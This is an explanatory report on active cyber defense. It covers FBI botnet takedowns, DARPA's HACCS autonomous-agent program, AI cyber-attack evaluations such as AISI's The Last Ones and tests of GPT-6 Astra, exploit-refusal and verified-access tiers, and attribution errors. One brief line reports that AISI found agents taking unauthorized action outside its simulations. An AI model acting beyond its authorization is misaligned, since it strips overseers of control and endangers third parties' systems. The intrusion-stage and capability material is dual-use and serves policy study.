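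Gootloader's operator had also entered many sites with stolen passwords, which still work after a site is cleaned until the owner changes them. The computers those sites had infected were a separate problem. The Justice Department counts at least 25,000 since 2018, while German investigators speak of millions worldwide, according to Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame*. Shadowserver is helping to find and warn the computers' owners, as it is for Sality.

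### How long the effect lasts

Emotet was a botnet of more than 1.6 million computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. In January 2021, police in several countries seized its servers and used its update system to send a replacement file to the infected computers. The file cut the computers off from the criminals and, on April 25, uninstalled Emotet but left any other malware in place. In November, the operators started again with help from another botnet, TrickBot, which installed a new version of Emotet on computers TrickBot already controlled.

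Qakbot returned sooner. In August 2023, the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent infected computers a command to download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified about 700,000 infected computers, more than 200,000 of them in the United States. The Justice Department also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency, and the attorney general said openly that the department had "hacked Qakbot's infrastructure". In December, Microsoft found a new version of Qakbot in a small phishing campaign aimed at the hospitality industry.

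| Malware | When the authorities acted | When it was active again | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet | January 2021 | November 2021 | About ten months |
| Qakbot | August 2023 | December 2023 | Under four months |
| LummaC2 | May 19, 2025 | May 20, 2025 | One day |
| StealC | June 2026 | Before November 9, 2026 | Under five months |

A domain seizure can do little harm to operators who are prepared, as the case of LummaC2 shows. Criminals controlled this information stealer through login pages on the web. The government seized two of its domains on May 19, 2025, and the next day the administrators told their customers about three new ones. The Justice Department seized those a day later. StealC's operators also adapted their infrastructure and resumed work after the June 2026 action, so German investigators and their partners had to track them down again, Presse Augsburg reports.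 In November the authorities took another 102 of their servers.

Despite these returns, cleaning infected machines can take away what criminals have built up over years. Once police uninstall malware from a computer, it stays clean unless somebody infects it again. Emotet's operators had to borrow another group's botnet, and the Qakbot campaign that Microsoft saw was tiny compared with the old network. But the cleanups couldn't do much to stop criminals from rebuilding, because the people who wrote the malware mostly still had their code, their contacts and a reason to continue.

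Researchers have measured this more carefully for "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas, Clayton and colleagues, 2019) used five years of attack data and usage figures published by the booters themselves. It modeled the number of attacks over time to test whether attacks fell after police interventions. Taking down individual booters led to significant but short reductions. An FBI operation in December 2018 that combined takedowns with arrests cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

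A later and larger campaign had a shorter effect. Police in several countries seized booter websites in two waves, beginning in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared attack records from several sources and tracked visits to the seized sites. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, after a median of one day. The returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, and worldwide attacks fell by 20 to 40%, but the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave made little difference.

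In before-and-after studies like these, a change that follows a police action may have another cause. Booters are also easy to restart, since their operators need a website and some servers, whereas Qakbot's needed hundreds of thousands of infected computers. And the authorities seized the booters' domains but removed nothing from victims' machines. The results are therefore good evidence that demand for criminal services continues after a seizure, but weaker evidence of how long it takes to rebuild a botnet after the FBI has removed its malware from the infected computers.

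A direct test of a removal would count infected machines before it and at regular intervals afterwards. Governments rarely publish the figures this requires. In June 2026, for example, authorities cleaned 14,971 WordPress sites infected by SocGholish, malware that shows visitors fake browser updates. According to the FBI's notice on Gootloader, 1,509 SocGholish sites were still active "from April to July 2026". That period starts before the cleanup, so the figure doesn't show how many sites the authorities missed and how many the criminals infected again.

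### The objection from privacy

In 2016, critics of the new warrants objected that one judge could let the FBI search thousands of computers whose owners had done nothing wrong. Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stopping Mass Hacking Act to block the amendment. Critics also objected that the change was made through the procedure for amending court rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) records the view that the question deserved "open consideration by Congress" instead.

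The government replied that the amendment only settled which judge could hear the warrant application. Leslie Caldwell, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, defended it in a blog post, *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*. She pointed to three years of deliberation with written comments and public testimony. She argued that the change allowed no search the law didn't already permit, and that agents would still have to show probable cause. Without it, she said, a criminal with victims in enough districts could make the investigation unworkable.

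Caldwell was right about the wording, but in practice a warrant that no judge could issue before is a new power. In its note, reproduced by the U.S. Courts (2015), the drafting committee also left a harder question to future court decisions: how specifically a warrant for a remote search must describe its target under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Those decisions depend on someone bringing a case, and an owner has little reason to hire a lawyer if the search did nothing but remove Chinese spyware.

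So far the searches have been narrow. The FBI copied web shells from the Exchange servers and evidence of Russian activity from the TP-Link routers, and the government says it did not collect the content of owners' communications in the router cases. No owner is publicly known to have suffered serious damage from one of these commands, but damage might not come to light, since an owner whose old router failed soon afterward would probably just replace it.

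The FBI can also reduce the intrusion by entering fewer machines. In 2022 it removed malware from the firewall devices that Sandworm, another GRU group, used as command servers for a botnet. The Justice Department said the operation did not access the malware on the thousands of other infected devices, but those devices still lost their connection to the group. The Sality operation also cut infected machines off from their operator without removing the malware. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reports CrowdStrike's claim that the operator has lost those machines permanently.

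If the operator can't reconnect, it may be acceptable to leave the malware in place to avoid entering thousands of people's computers. Deleting it is easier to justify when it can spread by itself, as PlugX does, or when another criminal could take control of it.

### What the FBI plans to do with AI

On September 9, 2026, the FBI published its first unclassified Cyber Strategy, which the law firm Mayer Brown summarizes on Mondaq. The strategy includes a Computer Network Operations program to provide tools for remote surveillance, evidence collection and disruption. The FBI intends to use these tools with court authorization when traditional investigative techniques are not enough. It also promises to "pursue the actor, not the victim" and to collect evidence by the least intrusive feasible method.

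The strategy commits the FBI to using AI for sorting large datasets, analyzing malware, deciding which victims to notify first, mapping criminals' infrastructure and supporting attribution. It also calls for rapid adoption of AI agents "where appropriate", subject to human review and legal controls. None of these tasks requires an AI to enter anybody's machine, but the strategy doesn't rule that out, at least in Mayer Brown's summary. It would matter a great deal whether "human review" means that an official approves every command an agent sends or only reads a report after the agent has finished.

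In the router and PlugX operations, the FBI worked out and tested its commands before sending them. An AI model could help with nearly all of that preparation. It could read the malware, find the self-delete function, write the command and try it on hundreds of test machines. The FBI would have a good chance of catching any mistakes on its own equipment, and the model would never need access to a victim's computer.

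An agent that logged in to each router and decided what to remove would need much more trust. It might cope better with unusual settings or an unfamiliar version of the malware. But the FBI could no longer tell the judge exactly what would happen on each machine, and a successful test on one router would be weaker evidence of what the agent would do on the next. If the malware already has a working delete command, the agent's flexibility would add little to justify that risk.

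## Why does this work need nearly the skills of an attacker?

In several of the FBI's operations, the hackers had left a way in. The bureau used the hackers' passwords on the Exchange servers and used PlugX's own delete command to remove that malware. A defender without such an opening has to find a flaw in the system and exploit it, much as a criminal would.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

In the earlier example, a thief keeps a company's customer files on a server rented abroad. If a government authorizes a team to delete them, the team has to break into the server, just as the thief broke into the company to get the files.

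The thief and the team both begin by finding the right machine and working out what software it runs, because the software determines which flaws it may have. If one company was too well protected, the thief could try another, and he lost an hour if he guessed wrong. The team has only one target, and if it picks the wrong machine, it breaks into a stranger's computer.

To get in, the thief and the team each need a password, an exploit or help from someone with access. The team may have an option the thief lacked, since the hosting firm might obey a court order to hand over the server. If the firm refuses, the team probably needs an exploit, and a more reliable one than the thief needed. An exploit that sometimes crashes the machine would only annoy a thief, but the team has to consider that a crash could cut off other customers who share the hardware.

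The team hides from the thief, much as the thief hid from the company's security staff once inside, because he could move the files or plant false evidence if he noticed anything. How much secrecy the team needs depends on who owns the machine. When the FBI cleans a home router, the owner isn't an opponent, so the FBI can announce the operation afterwards.

Both then have to learn where the files are and which other machines the server connects to. The thief can follow every connection he finds, but the team has to check each one against its authorized scope, because a server that looks like the thief's backup may belong to another of his victims.

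Deleting the stolen copies may be the easiest part technically, since it takes only commands that any administrator knows. But the team has to be more careful than the thief, who loses nothing by copying too much, because deleting too much may destroy another customer's records.

Thieves often erase their traces when they leave and keep a way back in. The team should remove its tools too, but it needs to keep a record of what it did so that a judge or the server's owner can check it. Any way back in that the team leaves could also let others in.

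The team therefore needs most of the thief's skills, and at most stages it has to be more careful than he was.

### DARPA's plan to automate the job

In 2017 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set out to build software agents that would enter infected third-party networks, find the malware and disable it. In its call for proposals, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), the agency argued that existing methods of cleaning up botnets were too slow and expensive. It wanted a system that would work even if the owners of the infected networks knew nothing about it.

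Keromytis (2017), the program's manager, told prospective bidders in *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* that most infected machines were outside American jurisdiction. He considered operations against individual machines feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe". His examples included Welchia and Hajime, worms that spread between devices without anyone's permission, apparently to protect the devices from other malware.

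DARPA divided the work into four parts. One group of contractors would analyze internet traffic to find infected networks, then identify the devices on them and their software versions. Another would automatically turn public descriptions of flaws into working exploits. When a bidder asked whether zero-days were allowed, Keromytis answered "Just n-days", the term for flaws that are already public. He cited Verizon's finding that 99.9% of the flaws attackers exploited had been public for more than a year.

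A third group would build the agents, which the exploits would bring into the network. An agent would move from device to device until it reached the infected one. If it couldn't get into that device, it might block the malware's traffic from a neighboring one, such as the router. Finally, a single contractor would combine the parts and test the whole system. DARPA called this contractor the program's "Voice of the Offense" and barred it from the other three parts to avoid a conflict of interest.

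The program had three phases of 16 months, with these targets:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's internet addresses examined | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy in detecting botnets and identifying devices | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Exploits for known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated networks for testing agents | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of the agents' code formally verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |

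Even at the final accuracy target, one judgment in twenty would be wrong. That would mean 5,000 mistakes in an operation on 100,000 networks. Some would be about whether a network was infected, and others about what devices it contained.

DARPA required exploits to be harmless even on a device that an earlier step had misidentified. An agent that found no botnet had to shut itself down cleanly, as it would after finishing its job. Contractors had to avoid disrupting the owner's systems or, where they couldn't, measure the disruption they caused.

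Each agent would also follow "rules of operation", which would set how far it could move, which devices were off limits and when it had to stop. The rules might let an agent stay to prevent another infection, but only for a limited time. When a bidder asked whether the networks could include the electrical grid, Keromytis said yes, and that the rules would specify whether and how an agent should act there.

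DARPA did not make stealth a priority, although it matters to most attackers. That makes sense on a home network, where the owner has no reason to fight the agent. But the botnet's operator may well have a reason, and could change the malware once he noticed someone removing it.

The most ambitious requirement was formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. By the end, contractors were supposed to have verified the rules of operation and 95% of the agents' code. Such a proof can rule out many programming errors, but not mistakes caused by bad information. An agent with a verified rule against touching hospital equipment could still violate that rule if it mistook an infusion pump for an office printer.

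Proofs of this kind also suit conventional programs better than today's AI agents, which run on language models. A language model's behavior comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody knows how to prove that it will obey a rule like "leave hospital equipment alone". Developers could run the model inside a conventional program that blocks connections to any address outside an approved list, and verify that program. That would keep the agent off unapproved servers, but the model would still decide which files to delete on the approved ones.

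One bidder asked Keromytis whether true cyber defense meant having the authority to carry out offensive operations. He replied that doctrine, authority and law were outside the program's technical scope, and that DARPA would hand the technology to partners with the legal powers to use it. That was a reasonable answer for a research manager, but the program's design already required capabilities that an attacker needs. Contractors had to generate exploits and build software that moves through strangers' networks.

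DARPA received 30 offers and awarded $8.7 million to Systems & Technology Research and $7.5 million to Arizona State University, according to ExecutiveBiz. Kudu Dynamics received a $7.9 million contract, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project* reports. Packet Forensics received $1.2 million to find botnets, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Find Botnets Before They Attack*. In the summer of 2020, DARPA still described the program as a focus of its work, Janes (2020) reported.

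DARPA lists the HACCS program as complete, but its description includes no test results and no mention of an agency using the system. We therefore can't tell from it whether anyone met the safety targets. HACCS is useful mainly as a record of what experienced people thought the job required.

### How far AI models have these skills

HACCS began before any language model could plan an intrusion, but several now can, at least in simulations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines in four subnetworks, and the AI agent starts without any passwords.

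The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database, which takes 32 steps. These include exploring the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones for scoring and allows up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt.

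Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

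AISI notes that these tests are easier than real intrusions because the agent starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI plans to add active defenses. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes simulations in which one AI agent attacks a network and another defends it.

How much these gaps matter depends on the target. Many infected home and office networks have no active defenders, so The Last Ones is a fair test of whether a model could find its way through one. It's a poorer test of whether the model could search a criminal's server while the criminal was connected. Because the score depends on milestones, an agent loses no points for damaging a machine it no longer needs. DARPA would have treated such damage as a failure.

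AISI also tracks shorter tasks, which it rates by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this trend predicted. Their success rates on the longest tasks were so high that AISI could no longer measure their limits well.

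Newer results come from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI to test the model. GPT-6 Astra had a 100% success rate both on short exercises in attacking networks and on finding and exploiting flaws. On longer operations, in which it had to plan an attack and recover from setbacks, it succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

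Astra's success rate at evading detection was only 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. An agent that cleans neglected routers may not need to be good at this, since DARPA put little weight on stealth. But it could be a serious weakness in an agent that enters the thief's server, because the thief may need only a few minutes' warning to move the files.

Irregular also tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware, without planting any flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered several zero-days. It solved none of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

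OpenAI judged the model somewhat differently, classifying it as "Critical" in *Path to Astra* (2026). That level is for models that can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. OpenAI's experts reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the computer underneath. The two assessments used different tests and possibly different definitions of "hardened". Either way, most servers that criminals rent are probably easier targets than the ones Astra failed to break.

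The evidence that agents have the skills is therefore fairly strong up to the point where they control the machine, but much weaker for the extra care a defender needs. AISI has also found agents taking unauthorized action outside its simulations, which raises separate questions about restraint.

### Why a refusal blocks the defender too

A model that can break into a criminal's server can also break into a hospital's, so developers train their public models to refuse some requests. The public version of Astra will review code and repair flaws but refuses to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw gives access (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

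The refusal protects everyone whose software has the flaw. It would also stop the team that wants to delete the stolen files, because the team, like a criminal, would ask for an exploit for a particular version of a particular program. The model usually can't tell who owns the target or whether a government has approved the operation, and anyone can claim approval.

In response, OpenAI began in April 2026 to focus less on restricting what its models can do and more on verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports. Anthropic and Google also keep their models' strongest cyber capabilities behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

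OpenAI added two tiers to its Daybreak program in August. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives approved organizations access to models OpenAI has trained to find flaws and build exploits. The company verifies customers' identities, monitors their use and requires legal declarations.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives completion rates by customer tier for requests that included exploit chains and login bypasses. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue customers, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version for Red customers, completed 95.0%. Most of this difference is probably due to refusals rather than ability, because OpenAI built the Cyber model on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sol did better than the Cyber model on one of the exploit-writing tests under standard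 conditions.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November, completed 95% of a set of tasks that involved exploiting systems remotely. Astra refused all of them for Blue customers, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). Blue approval would therefore be of little use to a team that has to break into a server.

Red approval might not be enough either. OpenAI lets customers use Daybreak only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorization to test or analyze. The company whose files are on the thief's server has no such authorization from the thief or the hosting firm. A government's approval might count instead, for example under the August 2026 program for vetted companies, but OpenAI's published guidance doesn't settle whether it does.

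Checking the customer doesn't remove every risk. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also considers the risk that a model takes harmful actions without any malicious user. An FBI agent with a valid warrant could still be using a model that exceeds its limits.

Restrictions also work only while other models lag behind. AISI found that two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It warned that this result cannot be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

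Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). They have a point, though a delay of several months still gives software makers time to fix flaws. Defenders can download the open models too, but a team that did so for an intrusion would probably have a less capable agent and would have to supply all the monitoring itself.

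### Which tasks need an intruder's skills

Much of active cyber defense can be done without breaking in. The table lists the methods roughly in order of how much intrusion skill they require, from least to most.

| Task | Need for intrusion skill | What the defender has to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Notify victims | None | Match addresses to owners and persuade them to act |
| Seize domains or servers by court order | None | Give the court an accurate list and keep legitimate services running |
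| Sinkhole a botnet through its domain names | None | Understand the malware and handle heavy traffic |
| Redirect a peer-to-peer botnet | Some | Use the malware's own protocol |
| Send the malware's own delete command | Some | Control or imitate the command server and test the command |
| Remove malware through a known flaw | High | Exploit many kinds of device without disrupting them |
| Delete stolen files on an attacker's server | High, unless the hosting firm helps | Get in, avoid alerting the attacker and leave other data alone |
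| Watch an attacker from inside his systems | Highest | Do the same, but remain undetected for weeks or months |

Only the work in the last three rows needs nearly an attacker's skills. Even some operations inside victims' machines need less skill than "intrusion" suggests. For example, deleting a web shell with the hacker's own password takes care and legal authority, but little skill at breaking in.

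The last three rows also differ from one another. HACCS could rely on known flaws because so many people fail to update their devices. A competent criminal may keep his server up to date, so a defender might need a zero-day exploit or a stolen password to get in. This is one reason to try the hosting firm first if it will cooperate.

The delete command in the PlugX operation was of little use to anyone else, because it only removed PlugX. An exploit, by contrast, can be used to break into any machine with the same flaw, so a model that writes one, even in a laboratory, has produced something a criminal would want. If HACCS had met its final target, its operators would have had a thousand such exploits.

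## How does a defender hit the wrong machine?

In 1998, hackers took sensitive data from American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. The attacks came from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) recount the episode in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, a mathematical study of retaliation against attackers whom the victim can't identify for certain.

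The investigators correctly identified that the attacks were coming through Abu Dhabi, but they were wrong about who was behind them. Microsoft made the opposite mistake in 2013. It knew it was fighting criminals who used the Citadel kit, but hundreds of the domains it seized already belonged to a security researcher.

Some operations depend on only one of these judgments. To cut off a command server, a defender needs to know that the machine is sending the commands, but doesn't yet need to know who operates it. Sanctions and retaliation depend on attribution, as does the question of whether a criminal gang is working for a government.

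### What an address doesn't reveal

An investigation often starts with an internet address in a log. The address belongs to the last machine the traffic came through, which may be a relay with several others behind it. Volt Typhoon used American home routers in the KV botnet as relays. To trace the connection back one step, the investigator needs the relay's records, but its owner may be abroad or may never have kept any. A defender who wipes the relay has correctly identified a machine taking part in the attack, but has still harmed another victim.

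In some denial-of-service attacks, the attacker forges the return address, which is possible with certain kinds of traffic. In 1999, the hosting company Conxion sent a flood back to its source. If the attacker had forged the return address, Conxion would have flooded a bystander.

A defender can also hit the wrong target when many parties share one internet address. A hosting firm can run hundreds of websites behind a single address and use the domain name in each request to decide which site to show. If one of those sites belongs to a criminal, a defender who knocks out the server takes down the rest as well. Some internet providers also put many customers behind one public address, and only the provider's records show which customer was using it at a given moment.

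IP addresses also change hands. A criminal can rent a cloud server for an afternoon, and the provider may then give its address to another customer. An accurate log entry from Tuesday can therefore lead a defender to a dentist's machine on Friday. The obvious precaution is to check, immediately before acting, that the machine still behaves like the attacker's, for example by seeing whether it responds in the malware's protocol.

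None of these mistakes requires anyone to deceive the defender. Some attackers do that too.

### Olympic Destroyer: evidence made to be found

On February 9, 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It deleted system files and brought down internal servers, the public Wi-Fi and the official website, so some visitors couldn't print their tickets. The organizers restored their systems within several hours, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a cyber law database. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), by the security company Kaspersky, reports that the malware also stopped ski gates and lifts at several resorts. Within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea.

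They all had some evidence. Talos, the research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, examined each clue. The malware looked for a file whose name resembled those used in a bank theft by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Like Lazarus's malware, it overwrote only the first 4,096 bytes of large files. It also shared 18.5% of its code with a password-stealing tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on Mimikatz, a free program anyone can copy. Its function for generating encryption keys had previously appeared only in malware from another Chinese group, APT10. It spread through a network in a similar way to NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017.

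Talos concluded that this evidence was contradictory and that the attacker had planted some of it. It warned against attributing attacks based on software alone.

The best clue came from the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in the programs they build, listing the tools and their versions. Kaspersky's automated similarity system compared this record with those in its collection. It found a perfect match with Lazarus malware and no overlap with any other file the company knew, according to the company's account in Security Affairs.

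Kaspersky's researchers had doubts, partly because what they had seen at an affected site in South Korea didn't fit Lazarus's usual methods. They checked the header against the program by hand. The header listed Visual Studio 6, an old set of Microsoft tools, but the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. The researchers explained on Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, that somebody had copied the header from a Lazarus file.

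The researchers also found a version of the malware with its genuine header. It was timestamped less than two hours after the attack on Pyeongchang's hotels, and Kaspersky suspected that the attackers had been in a hurry and forgotten to forge the header.

In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of Russia's GRU over this and other attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed that the GRU had tried to pose as North Korean and Chinese hackers. Outsiders can't check all the evidence behind these statements. As Talos pointed out in 2018, organizations with intercepts or informants may be the least willing to share what they know.

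The Olympic organizers could restore their servers without knowing any of this, but a government that retaliated against Lazarus in the first week could have cited a perfect technical match as justification.

### Turla: someone else's malware and servers

Turla, a hacking group associated with Russia, took over tools and servers belonging to Iranian hackers, which goes further than copying a fingerprint. The NSA (the American electronic intelligence agency) and the NCSC described the takeover in a 2019 joint advisory.

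The NCSC warned in 2017 and early 2018 that Turla was using two hacking tools, Neuron and Nautilus. Further analysis showed that both were very likely Iranian, and that the Iranians almost certainly didn't know Turla had them. Turla first tried the tools on victims it had already compromised with its own malware, then used them against new victims.

Turla also scanned addresses in at least 35 countries for web shells that the Iranians had left on other people's servers. A log file from one victim's machine covered more than 3,500 addresses. The web shells accepted only encrypted commands, so Turla needed the right keys to use them. The agencies inferred from the scanning that Turla knew the tools well but didn't know all the places where the Iranians had installed them.

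Turla had broken into the Iranians' own systems as well. It copied lists of their current victims, passwords for their infrastructure and recordings of what the operators typed. It also logged in to the control panels of Poison Frog, malware that security companies attribute to the Iranian group APT34, and used them to make victims' machines download Turla's software.

RFE/RL reported that these attacks would have looked Iranian to a victim. The malware was Iranian, and in some cases the command server was too. Even a careful investigator who checked for forged headers would have found none.

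Shutting down such a server would still have made sense, because it would have cut off both Turla and the Iranians, but punishing Iran for documents that Turla stole would have been a mistake. On some machines, an Iranian-linked address had installed the malware and a Turla-linked address had used it later, so each group was responsible for part of the intrusion.

The agencies worked this out by combining evidence from many victims and servers, including which addresses had connected to which pieces of malware. A company that sees only its own network has little chance of doing the same.

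### A good detector can still pick many innocent machines

Target identification has a statistical problem even when nobody plants evidence. Suppose a defender scans 1,000,000 computers, of which 5,000 are infected. The detector finds 98% of the infected ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the clean ones. These numbers are invented, but most people would call this a good detector.

| | Infected | Clean | Total |
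|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,900 | 4,975 | 9,875 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 990,025 | 990,125 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,900 of the 9,875 flagged computers (49.6%) are infected, so a defender who acted against the whole list would hit an innocent machine about half the time. The detector wrongly flags only a small fraction of clean computers, but there are 199 clean computers for every infected one.

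The same detector does much better where infections are common. Among 10,000 computers of which 2,000 are infected, it would flag 1,960 infected and 40 clean ones, so 98% of the flagged computers would be infected. A defender therefore gains a lot by first narrowing the search, for example to machines that have contacted a known command server.

In the first example, even a detector that met DARPA's final goal of 95% accuracy could produce a far worse list. Keromytis's slides don't give separate error rates for infected and clean machines. If the detector correctly classified 95% of each, it would flag 4,750 infected computers and 49,750 clean ones, so fewer than one in eleven flagged computers would be infected.

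A second check can remove most of the false hits. Suppose it confirms 98% of the infected computers on the list and only 1% of the clean ones. About 4,802 infected and 50 clean computers would remain, so about 99% of the targets would be infected. But this works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Both checks might flag a security researcher's computer that runs malware for study, since it contacts the command server and contains the malware.

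### How sure does the defender have to be?

Let *B* be the benefit of hitting the right machine, *H* the harm of hitting a wrong one, and *p* the probability that the machine is the right one. The expected result of acting is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*. If doing nothing counts as zero, acting is worthwhile only when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

If a mistaken action does as much harm as a correct one does good, the defender has to be more than 50% sure, and the list of 9,875 computers falls just short. If a mistaken deletion does 20 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%, so the list is far too inaccurate to use for wiping disks. A mistaken warning email might do only a twentieth as much harm as a correct one does good. The threshold is then 1/21, or about 5%, and the list is accurate enough to use.

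The values in the formula are hard to estimate. The defender gets much of the benefit while a stranger bears the harm, so a company that estimates the values itself may set *H* too low. It may also not know what the machine does, and *H* should be higher for wiping a hospital server than for wiping an old laptop.

Breaking in should also often be compared with another available remedy rather than with doing nothing. If a hosting firm will close the thief's account tomorrow, breaking into his server today is worth only what the defender gains by acting a day sooner.

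### When better detection encourages attacks

Baliga and colleagues apply a similar rule to attribution. Their model has one defender and several possible attackers. After a possible attack, the defender sees a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of the code, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. The defender gains *y*, a number between 0 and 1, from a correct retaliation and loses 1 − *y* from a mistaken one. It therefore retaliates only if the probability that the suspect is guilty exceeds 1 − *y*, which is the formula above with *B* = *y* and *H* = 1 − *y*.

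Because the attackers know how good the defender's information is, each one's behavior affects the others even if they never cooperate. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more and the others less. The others then face less risk of retaliation, so they attack more often too.

Baliga and colleagues prove that reducing false alarms never makes deterrence worse. Catching more attacks helps too if the defender always identifies the newly caught attackers correctly, or if detection and identification work independently. They also show that the defender can be better off missing an attack than noticing one it can't confidently attribute. Noticing such an attack triggers no retaliation against its author, but it makes similar evidence against other attackers less convincing.

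Two kinds of improvement can backfire. The first is detecting more attacks that are hard to trace to an attacker. In the paper's hypothetical example, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked.

At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks, and the rest look Israeli. A Saudi attack has a one-in-three chance each of going unnoticed, looking Israeli or looking Saudi. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. An attack that looks Israeli therefore has a 76% chance (16/21) of being Israeli, just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi.

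Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after such attacks, and Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. Some of those additional attacks look Israeli, which lowers the chance that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to 62%. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, so Israel also attacks at every opportunity, even though Iran now detects every Israeli attack.

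The other improvement that can backfire is making a signal more precise when it was already strong enough to trigger retaliation. Suppose the United States discovers a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. If an attack comes from a North Korean server but lacks that code, American officials may now hesitate, although the server alone used to be enough for them to retaliate. In the paper's numerical example, North Korea attacks in 25% of its opportunities before the discovery and 33% afterwards.

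These are constructed examples, so they show that better information can weaken deterrence, but not how often it does. They also require attackers to know about the improvement, since a defender who improves in secret can only gain. The model is also about punishment. A defender can clean a botnet without deterring anyone, so a more accurate list of infected machines is simply useful for that work.

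### Welchia: damage to correctly chosen machines

A defender can choose the right machine and still do damage. In August 2003, the Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Somebody then released Welchia, a worm that used the same flaw to enter computers and delete Blaster. According to *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc* (Naraine, 2003), it then tried to download Microsoft's patch, install it and restart the computer. DARPA later cited Welchia and other worms as unsafe.

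Welchia looked for other computers by sending them pings, short messages that check whether a machine is there. When thousands of computers do this at once, they can overload a network. The US Navy had kept Blaster out by updating its antivirus software, but it was still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems. Welchia got in before the testing was finished and brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill, as Route Fifty reported in *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003).

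The affected computers met Welchia's criterion because they had the flaw, but Blaster hadn't infected the Navy's network, so Welchia had nothing to remove there. In September, Welchia also disabled the State Department's system for screening visa applicants for a few hours, according to Naraine's *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (2003).

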